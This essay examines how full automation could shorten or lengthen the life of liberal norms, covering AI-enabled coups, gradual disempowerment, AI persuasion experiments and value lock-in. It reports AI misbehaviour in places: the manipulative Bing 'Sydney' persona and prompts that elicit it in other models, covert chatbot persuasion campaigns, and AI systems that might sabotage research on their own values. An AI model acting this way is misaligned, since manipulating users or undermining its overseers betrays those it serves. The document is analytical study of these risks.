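A leader who dismantles democracy step by step still needs officials, police and soldiers to carry out each step. Full automation would end that need, unlike any earlier loss of a labour incentive. It would also change whose values count, how societies compete, where people learn their norms and how long a set of values can stay fixed. Most of these differences would probably make liberal norms end sooner, but a few could make them last much longer.

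### Machines that police and fight

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers today, but that advanced AI could let a ruler replace these people with systems loyal to one person. They expect armed forces to be cautious about adopting fully autonomous weapons, but fear that competition will make them hurry.

Lost rights would then be much harder to win back. Black Southerners regained the vote because the federal government intervened, and Kuwait's parliament returned in 1992 after foreign troops had driven out the Iraqi army. In the long run, the chance of recovery matters as much as the chance of loss. Suppose a free country has a 20 per cent chance of losing its liberties in each generation, and an unfree one has a 50 per cent chance of regaining them. Over many generations, the country would be free about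 71 per cent of the time. If machines cut the chance of recovery to 5 per cent, it would be free only 20 per cent of the time, even with the same chance of losing its liberties.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that governments will stop fearing their people. They argue that markets and democracy will remain the best way to run society, even in the very distant future. One of their starting points is Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and they accept that under it elites have no special reason to share wealth if the risk of revolution falls to zero. But new technology may make powerful weapons cheap enough for ordinary citizens, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised. Leaders might then have more to fear than they do now.

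Cheap weapons would be a poor substitute for the leverage people have had. A government can end a strike or a mass revolt by granting what the crowd wants, but no reform can satisfy every person who might build a weapon. The danger would also give governments a strong reason to watch everyone. If cheap weapons made the threat of revolt permanent, Acemoglu and Robinson's model would predict that people would get welfare but not the vote.

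Goldstein and Salib also reply that AI agents may have goals of their own. A ruler who replaced human soldiers with such agents would have a new group to worry about, and if the agents were poor, they might want taxes and transfers too. This would restrain the ruler but not necessarily help citizens, because the ruler could buy off the agents alone. Citizens would benefit if the agents cared about citizens' rights. An AI officer that refused illegal orders, for example, would protect elections as a human officer can. Much therefore depends on what values AI systems have and who chooses them.

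### Whose values would count

Kulveit and colleagues warn that everyone could lose influence, including the people who own the machines. Davidson thinks power is much more likely to end up with a small group. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on their paper, Davidson agrees that wages would disappear but points out that the income from machines would go to their owners. Perhaps dozens of people are in charge of the leading countries and AI companies. If their AI systems were truthful, these people would know when competition was about to make them lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on limits.

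Davidson guesses that a future in which AI does what its operators intend but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. The reasoning behind this guess is persuasive. Owners have the motive and the means to protect themselves, while most other people would lack the means.

If Davidson is right, average opinion may be a poor guide to how long liberal norms will last. Most of the earlier cases concern average beliefs among thousands or millions of people, which change fairly smoothly. The views of a few people are much harder to predict. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population rejects votes for all. If nine people drawn at random from it decide by majority, the chance that they will reject votes for all is less than one in a thousand. For three people the chance is almost 3 per cent, and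 for a single ruler it is 10 per cent. The true risk would be higher, because the people in control of AI would not be a random sample and would have more to gain from ignoring everyone else's votes.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that elites who no longer depended on workers would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. They might also withdraw into isolated households served by machines and stop feeling that they belonged to the same nation as other people. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast, but such a withdrawal would hasten the loss of fellow feeling that Leicht expects among owners.

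Goldstein and Salib expect elections to keep leaders attentive to voters. They rely on selectorate theory, in which a leader has to satisfy a *winning coalition*, the group whose support is enough to keep the leader in office. Suppose a leader has $100 billion to spend, and spending it on clean air and good roads would be worth $3,000 to each resident. A leader who needs the support of 50 million voters could instead give them $2,000 each, but spending on air and roads would win more support. A leader who needs only 5,000 generals and officials could give them $20 million each, which would win more support than air and roads. The calculation would be the same if the voters didn't work.

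The theory explains what leaders do when they need a large coalition, but not why they would keep needing one. Votes decide who governs only if officials and soldiers obey the result. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Goldstein and Salib discussed how loyal AI officials and armies could make autocracy more competitive by freeing rulers from the need for a human coalition.

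Goldstein and Salib also reject the comparison with oil states. In the economist Hazem Beblawi's account, a rentier state lives on income from abroad that few of its people help to collect. Profits from AI would come from companies at home, whose owners could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to shut down production. If governments distributed the profits, ordinary people could buy shares, and the state would then depend on many owners instead of a few. If one private company owned all the AI, they think voters could easily tax it heavily or take it over.

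These replies work best while governments still obey courts and voters. Later, a state with machines that follow its orders could seize a company whose owners refused to pay. Small shareholders would also have less leverage than workers, because they don't run the machines and can't stop them. Still, wide ownership would leave fewer people dependent on the goodwill of a small group, and voters could demand it before they lost their leverage.

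### Competition without people

Societies that badly neglected their people have often lost to societies that did not. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a guardrail on culture. Beliefs and customs compete for followers, and some spread even though they harm the people who hold them. But those that did enough damage tended to disappear, because the communities that held them lost out to others. If machines did the work and the fighting, a society could adopt such a belief and stay strong. AI systems could even keep spreading it after it had lost most of its human followers.

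David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar argument about states in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks competition used to reward countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power. After full automation, he expects it to favour governments that restrict their people.

Duvenaud's main example is protest. Governments can tolerate blocked roads and occupied squares partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had unlimited free time, and AI to help them organise, he thinks a state that allowed today's forms of protest would collapse. Governments also need workers to move around and do business without asking permission, and full automation would remove that reason for leaving people alone.

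Duvenaud also expects citizens to become less tolerant of one another. When people earn their own living, a neighbour's success does them little harm. If everyone lived on a share of a fixed public fund, a neighbour who successfully argued for a larger share would leave less for everyone else, so people might care less about that neighbour's freedom of speech. He accepts that the argument is incomplete, because people could also campaign together for a bigger fund.

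Davidson grants that culture would lose an old constraint, but thinks human customers would impose another. AI might produce most books, films and ideas, but people would still own the wealth and choose what to buy, and few would choose an ideology that called for human extinction. People who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who flourished.

This is a good reply to the fear of a culture hostile to all humans, but it gives liberal norms little protection. Davidson expects a small fraction of people to own most of the wealth, so their tastes would count most. They would have much less reason to reject an ideology that restricted voting to owners than one that called for their own deaths.

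A rough calculation shows how quickly a country that spends money on its people would fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose that two equally large automated economies would each grow by 30 per cent a year if they reinvested everything they could. If one spends 1 per cent of that money on its people, it grows by 29.7 per cent, and a rival that reinvests everything takes about 300 years to become twice as large. If it spends 10 per cent, the rival takes about 30 years. In a war, however, a much smaller lead could be enough to give the rival an advantage.

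### AI as teacher and persuader

AI systems could soon take over part of the work of parents, teachers and friends in passing on norms. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) divides AI's influence on culture into three parts: it produces stories, images and arguments, selects what people see, and talks with people as a friend, tutor or therapist. Conversation may matter most for norms, because people partly form their values by discussing them. Whoever trains the systems could influence a whole generation at once, for or against liberal norms.

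Recent experiments show that AI can be very persuasive. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes.

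| Persuader | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| AI | about 13 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |

In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

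But most of the change soon wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If it shrank by the same proportion each month, it halved in less than four months. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. However, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a lasting effect on moral values, which are closer to liberal norms than opinions on a single policy are.

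People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a political question with a chatbot, which people seldom do in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A different group used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

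The hidden campaign changed support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. Four in ten people in the hidden campaign never encountered an argument about basic income. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those who gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

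Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it. This is some evidence against Sahoo's fear that people will not recognise a loss of their values because the values they would judge it by will have changed too. But eight weeks of arguments about one policy are a poor test of a change that might take decades and affect every subject.

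Companies that run commercial chatbots have to keep their users, which limits how hard the chatbots can push a view. A government that controlled every AI tutor would not face that limit or need to hide what it was teaching. Children would meet its arguments daily and have no earlier opinions to return to when the effect wore off. The quick fading of the effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is therefore reassuring about a single campaign aimed at adults, but much less so about schooling. The East German research supports this concern, since people who had lived under the system longest were the most attached to it.

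AI could also slow the decay of liberal norms. An AI tutor that explained to every child why courts should be independent would raise the transmission rate, *r*, even if the child's parents no longer cared. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of people believe in votes for all, and new incentives favour a support level of 30 per cent. Raising *r* from 0.7 to 0.9 in that example would delay the loss of majority support from about 77 years to about 260.

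### Values that do not wear out

In the earlier cases, every norm had to pass from one mortal person to another. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI able to do all human work would make it possible to hold values fixed for millions of years, which is called *lock-in*. They say much less about how likely this is.

The first step in making values last is to store them accurately. Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. A stored AI system could answer such questions if its makers had first spent a long time explaining to it what they meant. Keeping several copies protects the system from damage. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a century, the faults are independent, and engineers restore every copy to the majority version at the end of each century.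 The chance that most copies are corrupted in any one century is then about 0.03 per cent with three copies and 0.001 per cent with five.

The next step is to act on the values without changing them. If an AI system learns from experience, its values might gradually change. For important decisions, an institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original system, explain the situation to it and follow its judgement. It could also ask many copies with different experiences and take a majority vote. In the decay equation, *r* would then be almost exactly 1. Even an *r* of 0.9999 per 25-year generation gives a half-life of about 173,000 years.

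Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Regimes have ended because leaders died, soldiers joined a revolt or another state invaded. AI systems do not age, and a loyal automated army would not change sides. To rule out invasion, Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with no military or economic rival, probably one that most of the world's powers had agreed to create. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth, because it could give up growth and new technology to avoid anything that might change its values.

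Longer human lives would have a similar effect to lock-in if older generations kept their views and their power. The evidence is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that changes of leader were by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing.

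Goldstein and Salib object that no institution in history has had the dominance that lock-in requires. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent such dominance, and they see no obvious reason why countries or parties with different values would give up these safeguards. Finnveden and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that rivals who do not trust each other could build an AI system to enforce a compromise. They could also start with an arrangement meant to last a few decades and extend it later, so nobody would have to agree to anything permanent at first.

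Lock-in could preserve liberal norms as well as destroy them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might guarantee some basic rights and allow change only through approved routes, such as democratic votes. What gets preserved would depend on who had power when the technology became available. Liberal norms would need to last only until then among the people making the decision, so a half-life of a few decades might be long enough.

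All this requires developers to give AI systems the values they intend, which Finnveden and colleagues call an unsolved problem. An early failure came in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Sahoo stresses that nobody had programmed this character. The conversations users shared, and news stories about them, became training material for later systems. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, and that developers now usually adjust their models to prevent it.

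The basic income experiment is a more recent example of uneven control. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot matching instructions to argue for or against the policy. Users assigned the supportive version had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 1.8 for those assigned the critical version. The critical version also often acknowledged the policy's benefits before raising doubts. Velez and colleagues think supportive arguments were easier to fit into ordinary conversation, so the difference need not reflect the model's own values. But it shows that opposite instructions do not produce equal and opposite behaviour. If developers cannot give AI lasting liberal values, a dictator cannot rely on keeping it obedient either, and both might lose control to systems with other goals.

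Davidson doubts that AI will stay half-reliable for long. Systems trustworthy enough to help with research on their own values should make later systems more trustworthy. With less trustworthy systems, the research may fail or the systems may sabotage it. On this view, the technology for lock-in would either improve quickly or become dangerous to everyone, including the people who hoped to use it.

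### Speed and abundance

The fastest changes in the earlier cases took years, and most took decades, but AI may advance much faster. In January 2025, Carvalho cited expectations that AI would perform as well as any person across a wide range of mental tasks in under five years. Robots might take longer to do physical work, and companies and armies would need time to adopt them. But after five years, 87 per cent of a norm with a 25-year half-life would remain. Even with a half-life of six years, like that of the fastest-changing East German attitude in the 1990s, 56 per cent would remain.

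Most people would therefore still hold liberal norms when machines first became able to replace their labour. That is an advantage, since voters could use their remaining leverage to protect their position. It could also make them complacent, because surveys would show strong support for democracy while its economic basis was disappearing.

The years after full automation might be less stable. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could think much faster than people, and that inventions, wars and shifts of power might speed up with it. If ten years' worth of change happened every year, a parliament elected for five years would face fifty years' worth, and voters would have only one chance in that time to correct its mistakes. Goldstein and Salib rightly argue that the ability to remove bad leaders is more valuable in a fast-changing world, but elections would have to keep up with the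 changes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that harmful ideas would spread before people had learned to resist them, the way they have slowly learned to recognise spam and online propaganda.

Wealth could offset some of these dangers. Suppose that supporting everyone in comfort costs half of what a country produces today. If its economy grows 64-fold and the cost stays the same, that support would take less than 1 per cent of output. Owners might then honour other people's claims even if they believed in them only weakly. Wealth would also make it cheaper to build institutions that protect people's rights for a long time.

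Duvenaud expects this period to be pleasant, and possibly long, but not permanent. Machines can multiply goods and services but not land. If people occupy a tenth of the useful land, they will still occupy a tenth when the economy is 64 times larger, and machines could produce far more on that land. He imagines a future in which others consider a small group of people selfish for keeping an acre when the same energy and space could run millions of artificial minds.

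Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful but draw a similar dividing line. They think people might still find well-paid work even if AI were better at everything, because AI would be used for tasks worth even more. That would preserve part of the labour incentive. But they accept that wages could fall if AI were limited by resources that people also need to live, such as energy.

Abundance would prolong liberal norms mainly while land and energy were still plentiful, and how long that lasted would depend on how fast the economy grew. An economy that doubled in size every three years would be about a thousand times larger after 30 years. At that rate, land and energy could become scarce, and generosity could require more sacrifice, while many people who remembered working for a living were still alive.
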